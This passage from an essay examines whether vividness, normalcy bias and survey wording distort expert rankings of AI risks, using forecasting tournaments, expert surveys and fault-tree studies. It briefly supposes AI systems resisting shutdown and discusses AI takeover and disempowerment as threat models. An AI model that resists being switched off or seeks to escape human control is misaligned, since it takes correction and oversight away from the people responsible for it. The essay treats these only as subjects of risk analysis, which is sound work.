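But even a small effect could change a close ranking. In the 2020 survey, only about 3 percentage points separated the highest and lowest average estimates for the five named scenarios. Suppose the estimates for one scenario have a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. If vividness raised those estimates by 0.17 standard deviations, their average would rise by about 3 points, enough to move the scenario from last place to first. Nobody has shown that vividness affects experts' probabilities at all.

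Vivid scenarios may also seem more persuasive than they are. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive but did not change their own attitudes any more than people who received dull ones. A critic who watches a frightening film about AI and concludes that it must have misled the experts could likewise be overestimating its influence.

### Security threats and slow changes in the 2025 panel

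Saeri and colleagues suggest that such a bias may have affected their own Delphi study, because experts may have found the severity thresholds for security threats easier to envision than those for gradual social and economic change. An attack that kills a million people is easy to picture. The threshold for harm to democracy, "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", is harder to picture because it could happen in many ways and might not have a clear date.

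The panel's estimates partly fit this suggestion. The panel gave the highest chances of catastrophe to dangerous capabilities and to weapons and cyberattacks. But an unbiased panel could have given the same answer, because an engineered virus could kill a million people within five years, and most slow changes would need longer to do comparable damage.

The severity scale may also have lowered the ratings of slow changes. Saeri and colleagues concede that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, a political disaster had to be far worse than an attack to count as catastrophic, and even experts who could picture both clearly would have given the political disaster a lower probability.

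The specialists who rated each risk may also be especially worried about their own fields, as Saeri and colleagues note. This would change the ranking only if, say, weapons specialists exaggerate more than inequality specialists, and there is no evidence on whether they do.

The rest of the results don't fit well with a strong preference for easily pictured threats. Competitive dynamics and power centralization are harder to picture than weapons, but had almost the same average severity. With cost-effective measures in place, the estimated chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment was 11%, just below the 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. Vividness could still have added a few points to the estimates for weapons, but it did not push the slower risks far down the list.

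### Why did overreliance worry people more than its severity suggests?

Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 8th by concern but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations, one of which is salience. If salience is the reason, the risk is available to experts without being very vivid. They see undramatic examples of it, such as students handing in essays written by chatbots and colleagues accepting code they have not read.

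A different explanation is the severity scale, which covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and damage to democracy. People who rely too heavily on AI may lose skills, stop thinking for themselves or become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, but none of the ten areas covered these harms well. An expert could rate overreliance as fairly harmless on the scale and still be worried about it.

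The two rankings also treat disagreement differently. Suppose 15% of experts consider overreliance one of the three most worrying risks and everyone else considers it trivial. Its average severity would be low, but its 15% on the concern question would be above average, because each expert could choose at most three of the 24 risks, which limits the average to 12.5%. A committed minority could therefore have put overreliance in 8th place even if no expert was biased.

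The panel's public data could narrow this down by showing how often the 111 experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance chose it as a top concern. If they rarely did, the rest of the panel must have put it in 8th place, which would fit an explanation based on salience. If they often did and still rated its severity low, the gap between its ranking and its severity rating must come from the questions. Even the first result would not prove that the rest of the panel was biased, because people who don't specialise in a risk can have good reasons to worry about it.

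Competitive dynamics shows the opposite pattern, ranking higher by severity than by concern. A race between companies is abstract, so perhaps it did not come to mind as a worry. But the question asked which risks experts were most concerned about "causing harm", so an expert who fears a race because it could lead to an AI-designed weapon might reasonably have chosen weapons.

### Headlines and films about AI

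Experiments could settle some of this by giving people different stories about AI and comparing their answers. For *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public, using headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits.

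The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about present harms. People were much more worried about present harms overall, so the headlines narrowed the gap between the two concerns without reversing it.

This doesn't isolate vividness, because a headline also conveys information. Someone who learns from a headline that scientists fear extinction may reasonably become more concerned. AI experts already know about these fears, so the headlines might affect them less. There seems to be no comparable experiment on experts, and few people in the audience at Soares's Harvard talk called themselves experts.

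Roy-Stang and Davies also expect films to affect how people judge AI risk. People might see AI as more dangerous just after watching killer robots destroy the world, and as safer after watching a film about friendly AI. They also warn of the illusory truth effect, in which people come to believe a claim because they have heard it many times, and say that people underestimate its influence on them. Experts on AI risk probably hear claims about takeover more often than anyone else, so their knowledge of the subject might increase this effect instead of protecting them from it.

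Roy-Stang and Davies recommend listing many possible outcomes before deciding which ones to work on. This seems more promising than a general warning about bias, which did not help the people who judged causes of death.

Vivid stories could also misdirect money without changing how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observed that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism and taking resources away from emergency services that could respond to any disaster. The officials may have known that each plot was improbable but still found it hard to leave a famous target unguarded.

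### "That sounds like science fiction"

Films might also have the opposite effect and make takeover rank too low, if experts dismiss the scenario because it resembles a film. Yudkowsky suspects that *Terminator* makes takeover seem likelier, but he also argues that many people associate human extinction with novels and prophecy, so they don't think about it as they would about a flu pandemic. He gives no measurements of either effect.

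Kisielius and Sternthal's theory shows how one film could either raise or lower a reader's estimate of the risk. A vivid account of takeover brings *Terminator* to mind. The estimate may then go up if the reader remembers how frightening the machines were, or down if the reader remembers how silly the plot was.

A scenario's resemblance to fiction can be a fair reason to doubt it. Screenwriters choose plots that hold an audience, with little regard for how likely they are, so a film alone is no good reason to expect a robot revolt. But Carlsmith's case for concern about takeover rests on premises about incentives and the difficulty of controlling AI systems. Readers can judge those premises without reference to films, and once they have, the resemblance gives them no further reason to lower their estimate of the risk.

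Particular details may still justify rating a scenario as less likely. A scenario that requires robots with human bodies, a hatred of humanity and a final battle is less likely than AI takeover in general, because each detail is an extra condition. An AI system that resists being switched off is just as familiar from films, but there is an independent argument for expecting this behavior, since a system can't achieve its goal if it is switched off.

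Fiction is sometimes right, too. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, 31 years before the United States used one. One success is little evidence of how often such stories come true, but anyone who had dismissed the weapon because it came from a novel would have been wrong.

Some experts may believe takeover is likely but avoid saying so for fear of sounding foolish. That would distort their public statements more than their answers to anonymous surveys. It would mislead readers of those statements, even though it would not be an error of judgment.

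Researchers could test for these effects by giving two random groups of experts the same takeover scenario and telling one group that it resembles a well-known film. They would need to compare the spread of the two groups' estimates as well as the averages. If hearing about the resemblance raised half of that group's estimates by five points and lowered the other half by five, the average would stay the same, but the estimates would usually be more spread out.

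## When is expecting normality a bias, and when is it good forecasting?

Experts have reason to doubt an AI takeover because nothing like it has ever happened. People who expect ordinary life to continue are usually right. But disaster researchers have found that many people take this expectation too far, giving a break with familiar conditions less probability than past frequencies justify. They call this error normalcy bias.

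### The flood plain

In *Hazard and Choice Perception in Flood Plain Management* (1962), the geographer Robert Kates studied how people on American flood plains thought about floods. They relied heavily on experience and seemed not to worry about losses greater than those from floods they had recently lived through. Yudkowsky, who quotes Kates in his review of biases, adds that a society protected from small floods may build on the plain and lose far more in a large one.

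Suppose a river has a 1% chance each year of flooding a town's main street. Someone who lives there for 30 years has a 74% chance of never seeing it flood. A resident who concludes from this that the street can't flood has normalcy bias. Another resident checks two centuries of records, finds two such floods, and estimates a 99% chance that next year will pass without a flood. That resident also expects normality, but the expectation is good forecasting. If a survey asked only whether the street would flood next year, both would answer no.

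*The Continuity Principle* (1994), by the psychologists Haim Omer and Nahman Alon, argues that disaster planners and therapists should try to preserve or restore the continuity of people's work, relationships and sense of their own past. Normalcy bias gets in the way by making planners underestimate how likely or how large a disruption will be. Planners can also underestimate how well victims will cope, which Omer and Alon call abnormalcy bias. An expert on AI could make both mistakes about the same scenario, by underestimating the chance of a huge AI-aided cyberattack and overestimating the chance that society would collapse after one. The first mistake would lower the expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and the second would raise it.

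A low estimate alone therefore doesn't reveal a bias. How people respond when conditions change is better evidence. If a developer cuts down the forest upstream, the second resident should raise the 1%, because the old floods happened under different conditions. Someone who keeps the same estimate whatever happens upstream is not reasoning from frequencies. Giving an unfamiliar event a lower probability than a familiar one, when the evidence for both is equally good, would also suggest bias. The strongest test is to check, across many forecasts, whether breaks with the past happen more often than the forecaster predicted. The test has to include predicted breaks that never came, because counting only surprises would make normalcy bias look more common than it is.

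Past frequencies also leave a forecaster with a choice of which past to use. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance of at least one event in the next *m* years, after *n* years without any, as

m / (n + m + 1),

if every possible yearly rate seemed equally likely at the start. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years without going extinct, so the rule gives a 0.025% chance of extinction in the 74 years to 2100. AI research has existed for 70 years, since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, without causing extinction. Applied to that record, the same rule gives 51%. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of the danger from AI. The long record consists almost entirely of years without computers, and the short one is too short to rule out much.

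### A tournament about extinction

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought both kinds of forecaster together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological risk. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with one of the organisers, describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, which argued and revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasons at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

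The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, they instead paid participants partly for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They also gave prizes for good explanations.

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The experts in each row specialise in that risk, except in the last row, which covers causes such as asteroids.

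| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control | 0.0043% | 0.004% |

Superforecasters and experts agreed almost exactly on asteroids and similar dangers, for which millions of years of evidence exist. Karger takes this as evidence that experts do not simply exaggerate every small probability. The groups disagreed where the past offers less guidance, but this pattern can't establish whether the superforecasters expected too much normality or the experts too little.

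Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They say this would be puzzling if participants weighed evidence impartially, but less so if they looked for evidence to confirm their views when nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Some participants had simpler explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one said that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Slow replies can't fully explain the lack of agreement, since a later project in which 22 people debated for much longer also produced very little convergence.

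The institute also found that participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons too. Karger suggests that participants may disagree about something more general, such as how fragile the world is or how well governments respond to danger.

A general difference of this kind may not change a ranking. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI was 5.5 times the nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear war. The superforecasters, who judged both, put AI at 5.1 times nuclear war. The experts and superforecasters therefore gave nearly the same ratio between the two risks, although their estimates for each risk differed by a factor of seven or eight. This is reassuring about the order of AI and nuclear war, but the tournament did not ask anyone to rank AI takeover against misuse or gradual disempowerment.

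The level of both groups' estimates is open to doubt. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts were also much more likely to drop out (51% against 19%), and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risks. The superforecasters built their record on questions about elections and gold prices a year or two ahead, which may not be much evidence of how well they can forecast AI in 2100.

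Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. If people who are good at this task are also more accurate about the distant future, their lower estimates deserve more weight. Hadshar cautions that nobody knows whether they are. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which may only mean that they knew one another's views.

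### What the tournament got wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to results AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
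| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. If the four outcomes had been independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios between the columns. But the same rapid progress in language models drove all four. If they are counted as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

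A general normalcy bias, or habit of expecting things to stay the same, doesn't explain these errors, because the same people expected too much change in climate technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram, and the median expert predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

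Forecasters have also often predicted advances in AI too early. In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, known for his early work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists. Some participants in the tournament cited this poor record as a reason to expect advanced AI later than AI enthusiasts do.

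Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Both rules are ways of expecting normality, either that things will stay as they are or that they will keep changing at the current pace. For a technology that is improving quickly, these expectations lead to very different forecasts, and only the first resembles the mistake that Kates described.

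The institute explains the success of these rules partly by the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Such success is little evidence that the rules work for rare disasters. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance each year, and researchers penalize each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the disaster happens, 0 if not). A forecaster who always says 0% has an average penalty of 0.0100, and one who correctly says 1% has 0.0099. A forecaster who says 3% does worse than both, at 0.0103. Someone who thinks the disaster is impossible can therefore look nearly perfect, and a few dozen questions won't reveal the mistake.

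### Twenty-seven years for a Millennium problem

AI researchers themselves made the most striking underestimate. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked them when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. The researchers' combined forecast was an even chance within 22 years for proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and within 27 years, or by about 2050, for solving long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems.

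AI solved two of these problems within about three years. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. They built on a strategy that mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years.

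Then in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the result as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, with no human-readable version. The Lean community certified the proof the next day.

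Together with the Olympiad result, these proofs are strong evidence that most forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. They do not strictly refute the forecast, because an even chance of success by 2050 leaves some chance of success by 2026. One could also object that Alpöge guided Claude for months, although the Navier-Stokes agents needed much less time.

The researchers may still have had normalcy bias, but their other answers suggest that they were at least willing to change their minds. In the 2022 survey, their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. That date had moved by only one year since 2016, but a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, it moved forward 13 years to 2047. People attached to the familiar regardless of the evidence would not have made such a large change,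 though even the revised forecasts for mathematics were far too slow.

### Does faster progress mean a likelier catastrophe?

If experts underestimated how soon AI would become very capable, they probably also underestimated how soon it could become dangerous. Carlsmith's premises give a rough sense of how much this matters. Someone who is now certain that the AI systems he describes will be possible by 2070, but keeps his other five probabilities, would put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 7.9% instead of 5.1%. Most of the uncertainty is about what happens once such systems are possible.

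The tournament's forecasters showed something similar in a later survey, in which they were asked to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The survey used a slightly different definition of extinction and fewer people answered it, so the first row differs from the earlier figures.

| Median forecast of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
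| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters raised their estimate more than fourfold when they assumed AGI, so they did think that AI progress matters. But their new estimate was still lower than the experts' estimate without that assumption. The experts' estimate also tripled when they assumed AGI, so the ratio between the two groups' estimates fell only from about nine to about six. Most of their disagreement must have been about what happens once AGI exists.

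The same disagreement appears in the two groups' forecasts of economic growth. Both groups expected advanced AI this century, the experts by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The superforecasters apparently expected society to absorb even very capable AI slowly.

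Some participants argued that faster progress could also lower some risks, because AI systems may help researchers make other AI systems safe. Others replied that safety research was already falling behind. Neither a mathematical proof nor the record so far settles that argument. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been on the resolved questions and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was. The surprises about AI therefore don't yet show which group to trust on extinction, and better evidence may not come until the next questions resolve in 2030.

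### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for continuity, which centres on how slowly society absorbs new technology. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, "normal" technologies that changed society enormously, but over decades. Change takes that long because companies have to turn a new method into useful products, and other organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from them. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and production around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which gives people time to notice problems and write rules. They regard a catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative, and prefer policies that make society more resilient to many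 kinds of harm.

In November 2026, after most of the year's mathematical results, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. The Riemann proof fits this view well because Lean could check every step, whereas no program can check whether an AI system is running a ministry wisely.

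Their opponents hold that the past is a poor guide to this technology. Unlike electricity, AI systems may have goals and may improve their successors, which could speed up a change that was previously slow. Opponents can add that caution among hospitals and banks does not slow a terrorist, or an AI company that uses its newest system internally before anyone else has it. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates also argued that an AI system might need to succeed only once to cause a catastrophe. Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against one if no system in those years could have caused it.

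Some also argue that humanity's survival for 300,000 years is weaker evidence that extinction is unlikely than it seems. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that nobody can observe a past in which their own species died out. Anyone able to check the record would find that extinction had never happened, however likely it had been. But this argument gives no reason to think that AI in particular is dangerous.

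Neither position is a bias as it stands, because both rest on causes that people can investigate. The main question is whether human institutions will keep limiting how quickly AI has effects. Narayanan and Kapoor's case grows stronger if AI systems keep improving for years while organisations change slowly and keep people in charge of important decisions. It grows weaker if companies and governments quickly hand those decisions to AI systems they can't supervise. A supporter who didn't change their view if that happened would start to resemble the flood plain residents Kates studied. An opponent who expected an imminent break from normality every year, and never reconsidered when it didn't come, would be making the opposite mistake.

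### Familiar harms and new ones

Normalcy bias could change how experts rank AI threats by lowering their estimates for scenarios without a precedent. Dictators have long used new technology against their subjects, and criminals already use AI for fraud, but no machine has taken control of a state. If the correct estimates for this century were 6% for AI takeover and 4% for a permanent AI-aided dictatorship, experts who halved only the takeover estimate because it seemed unfamiliar would wrongly rank dictatorship as more likely.

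Some existing rankings look like what this bias would produce. In 2023, the researchers were most concerned about false information and the manipulation of opinion, which were already happening, and the 2025 panel did not rank misalignment among the five most severe harms. But that panel looked only five years ahead, which favors harms that already exist.

Longer forecasts make it easier to tell the two explanations apart. People who merely project the present should rate familiar dangers as much more likely than new ones at every date, while people who consider how conditions may change should close that gap at later dates. The estimates the superforecasters made in 2022 for 2030, 2050 and 2100 allow a rough check.

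| Superforecasters' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as one caused by AI by 2030, but less than twice as likely by 2100. Their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI overtakes their estimate for nuclear weapons by 2050. So even the superforecasters, the more sceptical group in the tournament, did not simply assume that the present would continue, although their estimates for AI could still be too low at every date. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, they gave AI the largest share, despite thinking nuclear catastrophe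 more likely.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to judge because it would begin with familiar steps but lead to an unfamiliar outcome. Companies have replaced workers with machines for centuries, and rich firms already lobby governments. An expert with normalcy bias might accept each of these steps but assume that voters or courts will restore the balance, as they sometimes have before. That expert would rank a partial loss of human influence high but a permanent one too low. In the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, the scenario without a takeover required only that humans permanently lose some of their influence, which may have made it easier to accept than full disempowerment.

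Nobody has tested AI experts for this bias directly. Researchers could ask the same experts to rank threats by probability over 5, 25 and 75 years, and to say how capable they expect AI to be at each date. An expert who expects AI systems far beyond human ability in 75 years, but ranks the threats the same way for all three periods, might be assuming that the future will resemble the present. But the expert might also have good reasons to think that people will keep such systems under control, so researchers would need to ask for those reasons and check whether the ranking changes when the expert supposes they are wrong.

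## How do the list of options and the wording change the answers?

Even experts who weren't swayed by vivid stories or attachment to normal life would have to fit their beliefs into the answers a survey allows. The survey's writer decides which threats are listed separately, which fall under "other scenarios", and whether people answer in percentages, odds or dates. Psychologists have studied the effects of such choices since the 1970s, mostly with questions unrelated to AI.

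### The car that would not start

A fault tree is an engineer's diagram of the ways a system can fail, with general causes as branches and specific ones beneath them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (2012, reprinted from a 1978 article), used one for a car that won't start. Its seven branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

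Some students saw the full tree, while others saw one without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Omitting these causes didn't make them less likely, so "all other problems" should have absorbed their whole share. Students who saw the full tree attributed 47% of failures to the three causes and "all other problems" combined, but students who saw the shorter tree attributed only 14% to "all other problems". Most of the missing probability went to the causes still listed, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

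Experienced garage mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate with a shortened tree but did not adjust fully for what was missing.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. Adding detail to the tree without splitting a branch had only small effects. This suggests that in a survey of AI threats, the number of separate items a threat is split into may matter more than the length of its description.

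Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the neglect of "all other problems". People may not think of causes that aren't on the list, may be unsure where a cause belongs and assign it to a similar branch on the list, or may trust that whoever made the list included everything important. That trust can be reasonable, but it would have been misplaced in the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, who chose the five scenarios that were most prominent in earlier discussions. A scenario's absence from the list meant that people had discussed it less, which is weak evidence that it was less likely.

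In that survey, the catch-all option had the highest median, 20%, but this may still have been too low, as the estimates for "all other problems" were in the car study. The fault-tree researchers knew how much those estimates should have risen because another group had seen the full tree. Clarke and colleagues had no second group with a longer list, so we can't tell whether 20% was too high or too low.

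Asking experts to name the other scenarios first might not fix this. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who had to think of more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to think of fewer. They found the longer task harder and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other reasons existed. Further experiments suggested that this happens mainly to people who know little about the subject, while those who know more rely on the reasons they recall.

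### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They suggested that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description *A* has a level of support, *s(A)*, which is the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. That evidence might be statistics, or just how easily examples come to mind. If exactly one of *A* and *B* is true, then

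P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory also assumes that a general description usually has less support than the total for its particular cases considered separately. For example, "homicide" has less support than "homicide by an acquaintance" and "homicide by a stranger" added together. Replacing the general description with its cases, which psychologists call unpacking, therefore tends to raise the probability people give it. In one experiment, people estimated a 58% chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Others estimated 22% for heart attack, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

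Unpacking the alternatives to an option, by naming each one, lowers the probability experts give that option. Suppose one of four AI catastrophes, including misuse, is certain to happen, and each has a support of 2 in an expert's mind. If a survey lists only misuse, the expert weighs it against "something else". The other three would have a combined support of 6 if the expert thought about each, but lumped together they have only 4, so misuse gets 2/(2 + 4), or 33%. If the survey also names the other three, misuse gets 2/(2 + 6), or 25%. If the expert instead judges each of the four in turn against "something else", each gets 33%, and the total is 133%.

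When people judge the probabilities of rival possibilities separately, the total often exceeds 100%. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 people at Stanford University that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences, and asked for the probability of each major. Only 7 gave totals of 100% or less. The paper cites similar results for physicians and options traders making judgments in their own fields.

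The totals also depended on the evidence. They were higher when the student had taken statistics, which suits every social science, than when the student had taken French literature, which suits none of them especially well. Koehler and colleagues propose that people neglect the alternatives more when the option they are judging has strong support. In the AI example, suppose new evidence doubles the support for each of the four catastrophes to 4, and the expert now counts only a third of the support for the other three instead of two-thirds. Each catastrophe then gets 4/(4 + 4), or 50%, and the total is 200%.

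A much more capable AI model could make takeover, misuse and an AI-fuelled war all more plausible, and experts could rightly raise their estimates of how likely each is to happen this century. But if experts have to assume that one catastrophe happens and estimate how likely it is to be each option on the list, the three probabilities can't all rise unless the probability of another option falls.

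Unpacking doesn't always raise estimates. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004), Steven Sloman and colleagues compared questions about a general category with questions that named a few examples followed by a phrase such as "or some other European country". Typical examples made no difference, and unusual ones lowered the estimates. The likely reason is that people already think of typical cases when they read the general description, and unusual examples draw their attention away from those cases.

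By this logic, the choice of examples in an AI survey could lower a threat's ranking. The item about dangerous groups in the 2023 AI Impacts survey mentioned engineered viruses, which most researchers would have thought of anyway. If the item had mentioned an AI-designed crop disease instead, the threat might have seemed less worrying, even though the item would still have covered viruses. Nobody has tested this with AI researchers.

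### The pull towards equal shares

The number of options can influence answers even when nobody has forgotten a possibility. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) gives an example from the stock market. One group estimates the chances that the S&P 500 will end the year below or above 7,000. Another group gets three ranges: below 6,500, between 6,500 and 7,000, and above 7,000. Both groups know that the index could end below 6,500, and both estimate the chance that it will end above 7,000. Experiments consistently suggest that the first group would give a much higher figure for that outcome, because it is one of two options instead of one of three.

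The probabilities people assign can depend on how a list divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), suggest that people start by giving every option an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The effect was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but it appeared even in leading experts on decision analysis, the field that studies how to obtain such judgments. Fox and Clemen argue that forgotten options and ambiguous categories can't fully explain it.

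A later paper, *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, models each answer as a mixture of the person's evidence and an equal share. In a simplified form,

judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × p,

where *p* is what the person believes, *n* is the number of options, and *w* is the strength of the pull. If *w* is 0, people report exactly what they believe, and if it is 1, they give every option the same figure.

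Suppose the pull is strong, with *w* at 0.5, and an expert believes a scenario is 20% likely. As one of six options, the scenario gets half of 16.7% plus half of 20%, or 18.3%. If the survey's author splits it into two equally likely parts, making seven options, each part gets half of 14.3% plus half of 10%, or 12.1%. Together, the two parts get 24.3%. The table adds two other scenarios from the same list.

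| What the expert believes | Answer with six options | Answer with seven options |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| 20% (the one that is split) | 18.3% | 24.3% in total, 12.1% for each part |
| 10% | 13.3% | 12.1% |

On the six-option list, the order is right, but the gaps between scenarios have shrunk. Splitting one scenario in two can move it up or down the ranking, depending on whether readers add the parts together. If they do, they will rank it above a scenario the expert considers more likely. If they don't, they will see two minor threats, each level with a scenario the expert considers only half as likely as the original.

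The wording of a question can suggest a list of options even when none is given. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no, while people asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday tend to think of seven. Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that probability estimates shifted towards one-half with the first wording and one-seventh with the second. Ding and Feldman repeated this work in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* and called the replication mostly successful, although the effects were weaker and two parts of the original found no consistent support. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The effect of wording that only suggests a list is therefore less certain than the effect of an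 explicit list, which AI surveys use.

### Equal shares in the 2020 survey

The 2020 survey offered five scenarios and a catch-all, so an equal split would give each option one-sixth, or 16.7%. The average estimates for the five named scenarios were all between 15% and 18%.

The nearly equal averages may reflect a pull towards equal shares, but they can also result from strong and opposite views. If six experts are each certain of a different option, every option averages 16.7%, even though none of the six felt any pull towards equal shares. The 2020 respondents disagreed widely, and their medians for the named scenarios, at 10% to 12.5%, were well below an equal share.

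The individual answers put an upper limit on how strong the pull can have been. In the formula, no answer can fall below *w*/*n*, because the equal share alone contributes that much. With six options and *w* at 0.5, the lowest possible answer is 8.3%. But 77% of the respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less, so for them *w* can't have been more than 0.3. This assumes that the pull is equally strong on every option, which may not be true if experts dismiss the scenarios they find absurd.

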